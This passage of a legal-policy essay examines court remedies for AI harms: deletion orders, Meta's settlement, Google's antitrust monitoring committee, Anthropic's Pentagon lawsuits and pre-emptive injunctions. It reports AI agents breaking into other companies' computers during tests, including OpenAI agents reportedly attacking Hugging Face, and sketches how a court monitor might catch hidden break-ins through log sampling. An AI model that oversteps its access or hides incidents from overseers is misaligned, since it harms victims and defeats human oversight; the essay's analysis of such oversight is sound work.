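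The Shamblin family sued over GPT-4o in the middle of that series, when the model was more than a year old. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month the court coordinated the first 12 cases. On December 1, almost 13 months after the family sued, the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT was a product.

A late ruling can still be useful if it sets a duty that also applies to later models. For example, a judge might hold that a chatbot company must interrupt a conversation once its own software has detected a suicidal user, and OpenAI would have to follow that rule with every model. A ruling only that GPT-4o was too agreeable would help the families who sued over it, but OpenAI could argue that its newer models behave differently, and the next plaintiff would need new evidence.

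Kahn issued his order about the alleged stalker before OpenAI could have replaced anything. He could act within days because the woman had identified one person, one account and an immediate danger, and because OpenAI could comply by leaving the account locked.

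## Court orders that reach inside technology companies

Judge Kahn's order about the alleged stalker was easy to obey and to check. Other orders and settlements have made technology companies destroy software, redesign products or admit outside inspectors. Such measures could do more about a dangerous AI model than damages can, if someone can tell whether the company has complied.

### Destroying models built on unlawful data

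The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has made several companies delete software built with data they should not have used. The photo storage company Everalbum used customers' photos to develop facial recognition after leading many customers to believe that the technology was off unless they turned it on. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the models and many of the photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

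The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers whom the software had wrongly matched. According to *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Rite Aid's settlement required it to delete the images and any algorithms or other products it had developed from them. The settlement also barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. But Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020 and settled more than three years after it stopped, so the order came too late for the customers its staff had already accused.

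The FTC targets the model because deleting the data alone would leave the company with most of the benefit. Training uses the data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If Everalbum had erased every photo but kept its models, they would have recognized faces as well as before.

Deletion is a blunt remedy for a general-purpose model. The effect of any one source is spread across billions of weights that also encode what the model learned from everything else. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods to remove particular material, but these often only suppress it, and further training can bring it back. The dependable method is to delete the model and train another without the unlawful data. If one document in a thousand was unlawful, the company would lose what the model had learned from the other 999, and millions of people might lose a service they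 use for unrelated work. Judges would probably hesitate to go that far. Anthropic's settlement with the authors requires it to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

A judge could make such an order less disruptive by letting the company keep the old model until it has trained a replacement. That would make sense in a copyright case but would work poorly for a dangerous model. The theory behind these orders also fits safety cases badly, because a developer can train a dangerous model entirely on legally obtained data.

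Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that it is technically hard to confirm that a company has destroyed all its data and models, and that agencies often lack the staff for detailed audits. An inspector can watch a company erase the copies it has listed but cannot rule out that an employee has kept another.

Deletion orders fail once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download. When a company has passed unlawful data to others, the FTC can require it to tell the recipients to delete the data and to get written confirmation. That works for a list of business customers, but not for thousands of anonymous people in dozens of countries, most of whom a US injunction would not bind. A judge could make the developer take down its own copy, but anyone who had kept a copy could put it back online, so the order would have to come before the release to be of much use.

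### The verdicts and settlement over social media design

Families and states have overcome social media companies' Section 230 defense by suing over how the companies designed their apps. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google substantially responsible for the harm that one plaintiff suffered from social media addiction and awarded $6 million. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children.

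Those damages awards did not themselves require any change to the apps. The amounts were also small for Meta, which takes in more than $375 million a day. The verdicts mattered more as a warning of what hundreds of similar cases might cost.

In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state during another trial. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) describes one agreement with a large group of states and a separate one with Texas, together worth up to about $18 billion. The settlement came about 34 months after most of the states sued in October 2023, and roughly four and a half years after families began suing in early 2022. Meta's own researchers had reported in 2019, about seven years before the settlement, that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

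Unlike the two verdicts, the settlement requires Meta to change its design. Kovac (2026) reported in *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* that users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. A default limit improves on OpenAI's optional parental controls because most people keep the settings they are given.

An investigator can test the time limit in Meta's settlement by opening an account as a 15-year-old and seeing what happens after two hours. TechRadar's *Meta settles its alleged social media harm case for $18B* is therefore too pessimistic about the limit itself when its headline suggests that the changes may be almost impossible to enforce. But the limit does not protect 15-year-olds who have told Meta that they are 30, and it is much harder to find out how many of them there are.

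Under the settlement's unusual payment terms, Meta will pay the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). Holt (2026) reported in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* that Meta promptly called on both companies to join it in setting time limits for teenagers. The condition partly addresses OpenAI's complaint about states that sue one company at a time, because it gives the states a financial reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube. But it also makes Meta's penalty depend on what its competitors do, which has little to do with how much harm Meta caused.

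### What the Tech Justice Law framework recommends

*Designing Technology Remedies*, published in May 2026, is a guide to writing such orders. Chapman and colleagues, who wrote it, come from Tech Justice Law, the group that represented Megan Garcia, and from research centers at Georgetown University and the University of Southern California. An earlier draft, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Framework for Remedy* (2025), reports that they analyzed nearly 100 US remedies and settlements between May and October 2025 and then discussed their findings with experts.

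They recommend combining changes to the product that prevent harm, tools that help users avoid or report it, and changes to how the company makes decisions. They prioritize banning unsafe features and setting safe defaults, because few people use optional controls. They leave out employee training, a standard part of FTC settlements, because they found no sign that it leads to better design. They also reject remedies that rely mainly on users' consent, since people who constantly face consent requests stop reading them.

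Some of the better ideas for these orders come from outside technology. Several opioid makers had to stop tying pay to sales volume, and a similar term could stop an AI developer from paying bonuses for releasing a model by a certain date. Tobacco companies had to publish internal documents from the lawsuits against them, and researchers still use those documents. A similar term would reduce secrecy in cases like the publishers' suit against OpenAI.

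Chapman and colleagues also want courts to require companies to keep measuring harm. They report that companies are cutting back on such research because plaintiffs use the results against them. Idaho's health department stopped testing its budget tool for much the same reason. Under one proposal, a company would exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and compare them with other users. This could reveal gradual effects, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, but it would be far too slow for a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

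The review collects the terms of past remedies but, for most of them, gives no measure of whether the harm declined afterwards, so it is better evidence of what courts can order than of what works. Chapman and colleagues do discuss the results of monitors for police departments, and they describe that record as uneven. Tech Justice Law also represents people who are suing chatbot companies, so it has an interest in strong remedies. The guide's skepticism about training and consent is still persuasive, because plaintiffs could easily win those terms and companies could easily accept them.

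### Google's technical committee

The most developed example of court supervision inside a frontier AI developer is a competition case against Google. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a group of states followed. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, and he issued his final judgment on December 5, 2025. The judgment limits Google's contracts with other companies and requires it to share some search data with rivals. It also covers generative AI products that answer questions on a wide range of topics. Mehta explained in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that he did not want Google to extend its dominance in search to AI.

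A technical committee of five experts helps monitor compliance. The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage as chair, the states led by Colorado chose Gerry Campbell, and Google chose John Abowd, according to PYMNTS. Those three then selected Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive, as reported in Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

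The judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) lets the committee's members interview any Google employee, copy documents, use internal systems and study source code and algorithms. They must tell the plaintiffs immediately if they have reason to think that Google is breaking the judgment or trying to get around it. Google pays for all of this, and failing to pay promptly is a violation. But the members may not speak publicly about their work, and they cannot punish Google. The plaintiffs have to take any violation to the judge.

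The committee was slow to start. Mehta appointed its first three members in January 2026, but they could not begin work until the two sides had agreed on their contracts. Google wanted the positions to be part-time, PYMNTS reported. The members were fully engaged only from March 30, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). In early April they asked to interview a Google employee who knew about security standards, and a month later Google still had not named one. The agreement on access to source code was also unfinished. This account comes from Google's opponents, who also acknowledge that when the committee first formally demanded documents, Google produced them within four days.

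Mehta had wanted to avoid refereeing small disputes, as Courthouse News reported, but the two sides kept bringing him more. Google asked to see everything other companies gave the committee that its members considered in making a recommendation. In an order of May 29, 2026, Mehta gave Google access only to important material the members had relied on, because he feared companies would otherwise be reluctant to talk to the committee. In August, the two sides were still negotiating who would cover the legal risks of the committee's staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). They had agreed on a list of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that members and staff generally could not work for until a year after leaving the committee.

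The limits on Google's contracts took effect on February 3, two months after the judgment. The data sharing depends on the committee, and in May the plaintiffs expected rivals to start receiving data in late 2026 or early 2027 at the soonest. In Idaho, too, the freeze on budget cuts came quickly, but replacing the tool was very slow. Mehta had expected the committee to need a year to start work and took this into account when he set the judgment's six-year term. Such a delay is tolerable in a market that Google had dominated for more than a decade. But frontier developers release new models every few months, so a safety monitor on the same timetable could miss several models before inspecting its first.

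The committee is nevertheless a useful precedent, because its rules specify in detail who chooses the experts, what they may see and who pays. A judge could reuse many of those rules in a safety case. The current committee cannot assess whether Gemini is safe, because its job is to check whether Google is obeying an antitrust judgment.

### Draft terms for a frontier developer

Suppose a state proves that Larkfield, an invented AI developer, lied about its safety testing, and that its agents broke into other companies' computers during tests. The judge wants to prevent a repetition. An order that Larkfield "ensure its models are safe" would be too vague, because an injunction has to describe in reasonable detail what the company must do. The judge might instead order the following:

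1. At least 30 days before Larkfield releases a model, or gives it access to the internet, it must hand the model to a laboratory that the court has approved. It may proceed only once the laboratory has filed a report on a list of dangerous behaviors.
2. Larkfield must keep complete logs of what its agents do and check them for break-ins. It must report any break-in within 72 hours of when it discovered it or should have discovered it.
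3. Larkfield must pay for a monitor, a panel of experts with the same access as Google's technical committee. It may not release another model until the panel has that access.

A breach of the testing requirement would be obvious if Larkfield released a model without a report. The laboratory could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which would show whether Larkfield had released a different version. The fingerprint would not reveal a change to the tools or instructions used with the model, so the order should cover those too. A secret internal test would be the hardest breach to find, because only someone with access to Larkfield's computing records would be likely to notice it. It may also be the most important breach to prevent, since OpenAI's agents were still experimental when they attacked Hugging Face.

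The first term requires a report but not a passing result, because judges have no agreed standard for how safe a model must be. Larkfield could therefore release a model after a terrible result. But if the report went to the state as soon as it was ready, the state would have 30 days' warning and could use the laboratory's findings to ask for an emergency order. Those findings would be far better evidence than plaintiffs usually have on the first day of a case. Mehta used similar reasoning when he required Google's rivals to renew their eligibility for its data every year. He rejected relying on audits alone because by the time anyone has a reason to start one, "the mischief has likely already occurred".

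Incident reports are harder to enforce. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack. The draft therefore requires Larkfield to look for break-ins, and counts those it should have discovered as well as those it did. Some victims would complain, but others would never know who had attacked them, so the monitor would have to check the logs independently.

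Random checks can work, though slowly. Suppose Larkfield's agents complete a million tasks a month, 20 of which involve break-ins that the company hides. If the monitor examines a random 1% of tasks and recognizes every break-in it sees, it has about an 18% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 91% chance over a year. The monitor could improve those odds by concentrating on agents with internet access. None of this would help if Larkfield left the incriminating tasks out of the logs, so the monitor also needs to interview staff and compare the logs with computing records.

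The monitor must not depend on the company's goodwill. After Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012, it hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy program. PwC found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Google's committee is better designed because the plaintiffs chose two of its first three members. Larkfield's monitor might still struggle to recruit, since many qualified people would not want to give up working for AI companies for another year.

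Larkfield could also delay the monitor by arguing over contracts, as happened in the Google case. The third term discourages this, because the longer the negotiations last, the longer the company has to wait to release its next model. A judge could also impose a standard contract if the two sides did not agree within two weeks.

Punishing a proven breach is the easier part, provided the penalty is large enough. A fine of $1 million a day would take less than 2% of the revenue of a developer earning $20 billion a year, and Larkfield might willingly pay that to release a model before its rivals. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for violating an FTC order issued seven years earlier, but it could easily afford the penalty. Blocking the next release would hurt Larkfield more. If Larkfield had breached the order by publishing a dangerous model's weights, though, the judge could still punish the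 company but could not recall the model.

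## Cases about government use of frontier AI and national security

An order like the one against Larkfield depends on the court being able to see what the company does. Courts see much less when the deployer is the armed forces or an intelligence agency. In 2026 a judge took only 17 days to protect Anthropic from the Pentagon, but that case was about how the government may treat a supplier, not whether the military was using AI lawfully.

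### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, letting software kill people without a human deciding to). In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses." According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

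On February 24, 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems or use them to spy. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

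The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. One, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under it. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, which it did on March 9.

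### Seventeen days to an injunction

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Lin is also the judge in Derek Mobley's much slower case against Workday.

Anthropic had asked for urgent relief, and it had advantages that Mobley lacked. The officials had announced both the punishment and their reasons on social media, so the company did not need discovery to find out what had happened. More than 100 business customers had contacted it in alarm, and it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue. Lin could also simply order a return to the situation of February 27, much as the Idaho judge had restored the old care budgets. Lin (2026) delayed the order by seven days and left the Pentagon free to switch lawfully to another AI provider. The government appealed but did not ask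 for an emergency stay.

The lawsuit also made the government explain how far the ban went. Hegseth had written that contractors could not conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In court, the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

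On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. To win on that claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action without the criticism.

Much of the evidence came from the government. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memorandum's date, Michael told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

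The government's technical argument also changed during the case. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

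Lin reached this result by comparing the officials' explanation with their documents and conduct. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, but she rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, which Lin allowed, but it does not explain why Hegseth told military contractors to stop buying Claude for their civilian work.

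### The appeals court's opposite answer

The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges did not want to manage military procurement during a war, and on Anthropic's side of the balance they saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude despite Lin's injunction.

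The court sped up the case and, on September 25, 200 days after Anthropic sued, upheld the exclusion 2–1. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic might have no kill switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

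The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. It considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth, who rejected it.

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary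 when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

Henderson's reading is more convincing. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, and many set conditions on their use, so the majority's definition could cover almost any developer. That definition also lets the Pentagon treat an open disagreement over a contract as a security threat.

The majority has a stronger argument about speech. In his ultimatum, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term, not that it stop criticizing the government. Lin answered that nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The courts were also reviewing different measures. A disagreement over a contract might explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why the president told every civilian agency to drop it. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's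 conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Supporters of the request include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has defeated one designation but remains subject to the other.

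### What the lawsuit left out

Neither court decided whether the military may let AI choose whom to kill, or whether the government may use it to analyze the lives of millions of Americans. Anthropic was defending its own business and speech. Even if Anthropic had won in both courts, the rulings would not have stopped the Pentagon from buying another company's model and using it for both purposes.

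Anthropic would also have struggled to challenge a particular military use, because it cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. Its limits on use existed only in the contract. One of its executives questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Michael then cited this in his memorandum as a reason to distrust the company, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. A supplier is one of the few outsiders who might learn that the military has misused a model, and the designation gives other suppliers a reason not to ask how the military uses their models.

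### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Maven, an AI-enabled military system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

AI's role in the strike is disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web in June reported Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon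 had not released its findings by November 26.

More than one of these accounts could be true. A program might correctly process an old record that listed the school as a military building, and an officer might then approve the strike after reviewing it for a few seconds. Finding out would require Maven's logs, the dates of the images and the record of who checked the target. Discovery could produce these in an ordinary lawsuit, but a parent from Minab who sued in the United States would probably lose long before discovery.

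One obstacle is the government's immunity from most lawsuits. Congress lets people sue the United States for negligence, but not over injuries in a foreign country or over combat in wartime. *Koohi v. United States* (1992) is a close precedent. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a Navy cruiser with a computerized air defense system called Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Families sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims, reasoning that the military owes no duty of care to the people it attacks in combat, even by mistake, and that holding the manufacturers liable would indirectly create such a duty. The same reasoning would probably protect Palantir and Anthropic. The families eventually received money through a settlement between the United States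 and Iran.

A judge might also call the strike's legality a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress, or that no legal standard can answer. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused for this reason to decide whether the United States was wrong to destroy a medicine factory in Sudan. In 2017 it dismissed a suit by relatives of two men killed by a drone in Yemen, who had asked only for a declaration that the strike was illegal. The relatives suspected that analysts had chosen the target from a pattern of behavior without knowing who the men were, a kind of inference that AI makes easier. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal but called congressional oversight "a joke".

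Courts do not apply the political question doctrine consistently, and the *Koohi* judges thought they could decide the airliner case. But even a judge willing to hear a case about Minab would face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it could reasonably endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the crash of a military plane that was testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report from the victims' widows without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described failures in the plane's maintenance and said little about the secret equipment. A judge can inspect such evidence in private, which would have prevented that mistake, but is not required to.

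The privilege can also protect companies. In 2010 an appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit accusing a Boeing subsidiary of helping the CIA fly prisoners to places where they were tortured. The majority thought the company could not defend itself without exposing secrets.

### Surveillance that nobody can prove

Americans under government surveillance at home are in a stronger legal position than families in Minab, because the Fourth Amendment protects them from unreasonable searches. Their main difficulty is proving that the government watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups lacked standing to challenge a surveillance law, because they could only guess that the government was intercepting their calls.

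A few months later, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now show that the program affected it. In 2015 an appeals court held that the law did not authorize the program. The judges could review mass surveillance once they had a plaintiff, but they had one only because of the leak. An AI system that searches data the government already holds would be even harder to notice, since no phone company would receive an order.

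Even when a plaintiff gets past these barriers, judges tend to defer to officials on security, giving their judgment extra weight. The D.C. Circuit did so in its Anthropic ruling, as the Supreme Court had in its ruling on the Navy's sonar. Some deference is sensible, since a judge who wrongly disables a weapon system may get soldiers killed. But deference is a poor reason to accept an explanation that officials' own records contradict, as Lin found they did in Anthropic's case.

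### Civilian agencies and chatbots

Lin also reviewed civilian agencies' actions, for which evidence was easier to obtain. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is unlawful or arbitrary, and the agency has to produce the record behind the decision. The record showed that agencies abandoned Claude within hours or days of Trump's post. State Department staff were told in one message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

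The government's lawyers called this "internal IT housekeeping". Lin disagreed and ruled against eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, because they had carried out an unconstitutional order. Five others, including NASA, won on this claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. An agency that had compared Claude with a rival and recorded why it preferred the rival would have faced little legal risk.

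These agencies had stopped using a chatbot. Cases about decisions that a chatbot helped to make will be harder, but Lin's method should work for those too. If an agency had a chatbot choose which research grants to cancel, the researchers would know that they had lost money, and the prompts and answers would arguably belong in the record. A judge could then compare them with the official reasons. The agency could prevent this by not saving the conversations, so requiring agencies to keep them would be a simple way to make judicial review more useful.

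Courts' ability to review a government's use of AI depends as much on the government's openness about it as on the legal rule. British judges could review police facial recognition because officers had put up signs near the cameras. A border agency that secretly used a language model to pick travelers for questioning could invoke national security even though it is a civilian deployer, and most of the people it stopped would never learn why.

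## Attempts to stop a risky technology before it does harm

The judges in the Anthropic cases were reviewing a punishment that officials had already imposed. Someone who wants to stop a technology in advance can offer only a prediction of harm. Plaintiffs tried to stop engineered bacteria in 1983 and a particle collider in 2008, and only the plaintiffs in the bacteria case won. Florida and four nonprofits are now trying to do the same with frontier AI.

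### The bacteria that had to wait for a study

In 1983 scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage. The natural strain makes a protein that helps ice form on leaves, and the scientists had removed the gene for it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, approved the trial. That September the activist Jeremy Rifkin, his Foundation on Economic Trends and several others sued.

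The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the bacteria would hurt anything. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it, or to explain why no full study is needed. Judge John Sirica stopped the field trial on potatoes on May 16, 1984 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1984). An appeals court agreed in February 1985 that the NIH had not adequately considered whether it needed a full study (ELR, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1985). The agency had said very little about whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field. The court kept the ban on the potato trial but lifted Sirica's broader ban on approving other releases.

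The university sprayed its potatoes in April 1987, almost three years after the injunction. The court caused only part of that delay, because the Environmental Protection Agency had also begun to regulate such trials, local residents objected, and opponents sued again. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) records that in March 1986 a judge upheld one of the agency's permits for testing altered bacteria. The trials did no known harm, but that does not make the injunction a mistake, since at the time nobody had done the study that would have shown the trial was safe.

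Judge Sirica could act before the release because the NIH had to approve the field trial first. The plaintiffs therefore knew what was planned and could point to a missing study. An AI developer needs no federal approval to train a model, so nobody can sue an agency for approving the training too hastily.

### A collider accused of endangering the Earth

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued without a lawyer in federal court in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider, a 17-mile ring under the French-Swiss border in which physicists smash particles together. They feared it could create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the planet. CERN, the European organization that runs the collider, has immunity from lawsuits in Switzerland and France. Wagner and Sancho instead sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the machine, under the same environmental law that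 Rifkin had used.

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008 because the American role was too small for the law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics. In August 2010, nine months after CERN began colliding particles, an appeals court upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs lacked standing. It considered their fear speculative, and the US government had no power to stop the collider.

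No judge ever ruled on whether the collider was safe. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) tried to work out how one could have done so. He argues that if courts refuse such cases, scientists become the only judges of whether their own experiments are safe. But if courts stop whatever they cannot understand, anyone can halt complicated research with a frivolous claim.

Johnson found that American courts can forbid conduct just because it is too dangerous, though they rarely do. His best example is a 1946 case in which a railroad wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up a mountainside above its tracks. The trial judge refused because a landslide would kill someone only if it coincided with a passing train. The appeals court reversed him and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle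 would justify banning trains too. The danger was also much better understood than that of a black hole, because the trial judge had found that some slipping was probable.

Johnson says people seldom ask for such orders because regulators and the police deal with most dangers, and because people rarely know in advance who will injure them. Both reasons are weaker for frontier AI, because few binding safety rules cover it and only a handful of companies build it.

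### Weighing one chance in a million

Judges sometimes decide whether someone was careless with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A precaution is worth taking if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident and *L* the loss if it happens. Johnson shows that the formula breaks down when the loss is everything. If the end of the world is an infinite loss, a probability of exactly zero gives an expected loss of zero, while one in a trillion gives an infinite one. The physicists had said that the collider posed no risk "of any significance whatsoever", which could mean either number.

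Assigning humanity a finite monetary value avoids treating its loss as infinite but creates a new problem. Judge Richard Posner had done this for an older collider on Long Island, assuming a one-in-a-million chance of disaster over ten years. The table applies that probability to the values Johnson discusses.

| How to value the loss | Total loss | Expected loss at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
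| Posner: $50,000 per life, doubled for future people, then discounted | $500 trillion | $500 million |
| Johnson's variation: $35,000 per life | $180 trillion | $180 million |
| $5 million for each person alive | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion |
| $129,000 per year of life until the sun destroys the Earth | $3.87 septillion | about $4 quintillion |

Posner valued the research at $2.1 billion and put its cost at $1.7 billion, so his expected loss of $500 million gave the collider a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the value of the research to $3 billion, used the lower value per life, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future people, but including it would still leave a gain of about $950 million. The figures in the last two rows would rule out the collider and many other activities. Johnson also notes that American injury law generally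 awards nothing for death itself, so a quick end to the world might count as no loss.

Johnson is right that a judge could get almost any answer this way. The formula is somewhat more useful for AI, because many researchers put the chance of a catastrophe far above one in a million. At 1%, even the lowest value in the table gives an expected loss of $1.8 trillion. The dollar value assigned to a life then matters less than whether 1% is close to right and how many trillions AI might be worth.

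### Judging the scientists instead of the science

Johnson's solution is for judges to examine the people who vouch for a project's safety. He suggests looking for four problems:

- **Weak theory.** The science behind the assurance may be new or changing quickly.
- **Faulty work.** The safety analysis may contain bad data, wrong assumptions or miscalculations.
- **Groupthink and neglect.** Well-meaning people may have talked themselves into confidence. Investigators blamed the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* as much on NASA's culture as on the foam that hit its wing.
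- **Self-interest.** The experts may have careers or money at stake.

Judges know how to do this kind of work. Judge Lin did something similar when she compared the Pentagon's explanation with its own emails. A judge can use the method to decide how far to trust an assurance, but not to estimate how likely the disaster is. Most ambitious research involves new theories and people whose careers depend on it, so a judge who applied the method strictly could stop a lot of harmless work. Johnson took no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider.

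Johnson's method may work better on AI developers. Discovery could show whether a company overruled its safety staff or shortened its tests to meet a release date. Almost everyone at CERN said that the collider was safe, and Johnson gave this little weight because they all had a stake in it. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A warning that could hurt the speaker's business usually deserves more weight than a reassurance that helps it, although a company can also profit from making its product sound powerful.

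The CERN physicist John Ellis said the way to end the argument was to get the collider working. Johnson objected that running it would prove nothing, because a tiny black hole could grow unnoticed for a long time. Similarly, a model's first months without a disaster don't prove that it is safe, because its users may not yet have found its most dangerous abilities.

### A first attempt against OpenAI

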